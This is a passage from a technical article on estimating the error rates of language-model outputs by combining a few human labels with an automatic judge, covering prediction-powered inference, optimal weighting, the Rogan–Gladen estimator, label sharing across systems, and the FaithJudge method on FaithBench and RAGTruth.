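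Suppose people label 200 outputs and find 16 errors. The detector catches 14 of them, misses two and raises six false alarms. It also flags 1,100 of 10,000 unlabelled outputs, or 11%. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the error rate as 11% + (2 − 6)/200, or 9%, while the labels alone would give 8%. The detector flagged only 10% of the labelled outputs, so that sample probably contained slightly fewer errors than usual, and PPI adjusts for this.

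The estimate is unbiased even if the detector is poor, as long as the labelled outputs are a random sample of the same system's outputs and were not used in training. A set enriched with likely errors needs reweighting. ARES does not fully meet the training condition, because it also uses its labelled set to decide when to stop training, so its judge may look slightly better on those examples than it is.

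Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance for yes-or-no labels. With $p$ for the share of outputs flagged, $a$ for the share that are false alarms and $b$ for the share with a missed error, it comes to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{n}.$$

In the example, $a$ is 3% and $b$ is 1%, so the combined estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The standard error from the labels alone is 1.9 points, and matching the combined estimate would take roughly 350 labels.

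Now suppose a weaker detector raises 14 false alarms and misses six of the 16 errors. The standard error rises to 2.2 points, so adding 10,000 automatic verdicts has made the estimate less precise. As a rule of thumb for rare errors, PPI in this form helps only if the detector makes fewer mistakes on the labelled set than there are real errors in it. The first detector made eight mistakes and the second made 20, so only the first helps.

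The remedy is to give the detector's verdicts a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = h + \lambda\,(u - v).$$

Here $h$ is the share of labelled outputs in which people found an error, and $u$ and $v$ are the shares that the detector flags among the unlabelled and the labelled outputs. At $\lambda = 1$ this is the original estimator, and at $\lambda = 0$ it uses only the human labels. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, and a well-chosen weight never does worse than the labels alone. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, the standard errors for the two detectors are:

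| Estimate | 6 false alarms, 2 misses | 14 false alarms, 6 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |
| PPI, full weight | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |
| PPI, best weight | 1.3 points (λ = 0.68) | 1.7 points (λ = 0.38) |

### How good the detector has to be

In practice, the team has to estimate the best weight from its few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors in this estimate can cancel the benefit. For normally distributed scores, the weighting helps only if the correlation between automatic and human labels is at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.07 with 200 labels and 0.24 with 20. Using the same labels to set the weight and compute the final estimate also introduces a bias and tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the labelled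 set in two, setting the weight on one half and computing the final estimate on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results.

With the best weight and plenty of unlabelled outputs, the variance falls by a fraction $\rho^2$, the squared correlation. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) uses simulations to derive a rule of thumb that a judge is worthwhile if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The two detectors in the example have $\rho^2$ values of 0.58 and 0.21.

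This standard is hard to meet when errors are rare. If Perplexity Decider and GPT-6 Sol kept their RAGTruth error rates at a 5% base rate, $\rho^2$ would be 0.33 for Perplexity Decider and 0.09 for GPT-6 Sol. So a judge with 83% balanced accuracy could reduce the variance by less than a tenth.

Arawjo's software does not apply PPI with fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is very low for rare errors, because if 5% of outputs contain errors, a random sample of 15 has a 46% chance of containing none. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried between 25 and 400 labels and concluded that ARES needs at least 150.

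Their results on faithfulness are less impressive in this light. They tested ARES on two parts of AIS, a human-labelled benchmark, with 200 labels for each:

| | Dialogue replies | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| True share of faithful outputs | 45.8% | 85.9% |
| ARES estimate | 47.8% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy of the judge | 62.5% | 84.0% |
| Standard error of 200 labels alone | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |

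The paper presents estimates within 2.5 points of the truth as a success, but 200 labels alone would often come as close. Judges with these accuracies make too many mistakes for full-weight PPI to help. If their mistakes were split evenly between misses and false alarms, the standard errors would be about 4.7 and 3.2 points, both larger than with the labels alone.

Skipping the correction is still riskier. Arawjo warns against running significance tests on a judge's raw scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", presumably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when the judge's scores have little random noise.

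### Sharing labels between systems

Labelling 200 outputs for every system under comparison is expensive, and reusing one labelled set would reduce the expense. ARES reused one set in its main experiments, but these tested relevance rather than faithfulness. Its figure of 78% fewer annotations comes from comparing 300 labels in total with 1,350, which is 150 for each of nine simulated systems.

A PPI correction shared across systems can be wrong even if the judge has the same miss and false-positive rates on every system. Suppose a judge misses 10% of errors and flags 10% of faithful outputs. The right correction to the share of outputs it flags is −4 points for a system with errors in 30% of its outputs, and −8 points for a system with errors in 10%.

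An older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, avoids this problem. It uses the labels to estimate the judge's recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, then solves for the error rate:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{RG}} = \frac{p-f}{r-f}.$$

The base rate can now differ between systems, but $r$ and $f$ must be the same for all of them. The method is also less precise than PPI, as Chen and colleagues prove for large samples. Its standard errors are about 1.7 and 3.8 points for the two detectors in the worked example.

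*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing labels can badly mislead when one system's answers are harder for the judge to assess than another's. The study compared two models' answers to exam questions, so it measured correctness rather than faithfulness. On biology questions, one judge's $r-f$ was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, which is close to guessing. In one comparison that reused labels, the corrected estimate ranked the wrong model higher, and its confidence interval excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends measuring $r-f$ separately for each system before sharing labels, which reduces the number of labels that sharing saves.

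### Showing labelled examples to a judge

PPI corrects an overall rate but doesn't change individual verdicts. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, use human labels to improve the verdicts. Their method, FaithJudge, gives a language model the article, the summary to check, and other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors.

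FaithBench suits this design because it has ten annotated summaries per article, so the judge can see nine while it assesses the tenth. The table gives balanced accuracy on the summaries labelled either consistent or clearly wrong. The middle column shows each model's best result on whole summaries or separate claims without examples:

| Judge | No examples | Nine annotated summaries |
|---|---|---|
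| o3-mini, high reasoning | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

Four of these models improved by 11 to 15 points, and the fifth did not improve. On RAGTruth, o3-mini improved from 80.3% to 84.9% on summaries, from 81.6% to 85.4% on answers, and from 75.1% to 85.1% on descriptions of businesses. FaithBench had more room for improvement because it contains articles on which detectors disagreed.

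With o3-mini, FaithJudge still passed 74 of 396 clearly wrong summaries (19%) and flagged 27 of 203 consistent ones (13%). Recall improved as the prompt included more annotated summaries, but the false-alarm rate rose slightly.

The annotations can act as a partial answer key, because if several models misread the same sentence in an article, the judge has already been given a human annotation of that mistake. This helps when the articles stay fixed and only the models change, as in the public ranking that Tamber and colleagues maintain. For the ten models in FaithBench, FaithJudge ordered six of the 45 pairs of models differently from the human labels, while the older ranking based on HHEM ordered 16 differently.

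A deployed system usually receives new documents that don't come with nine annotated summaries each. A team could show the judge labelled examples from other documents, but those would teach it only what the team counts as an error, not which mistakes to expect in the new document. FaithJudge's gains don't indicate how much such examples would help.
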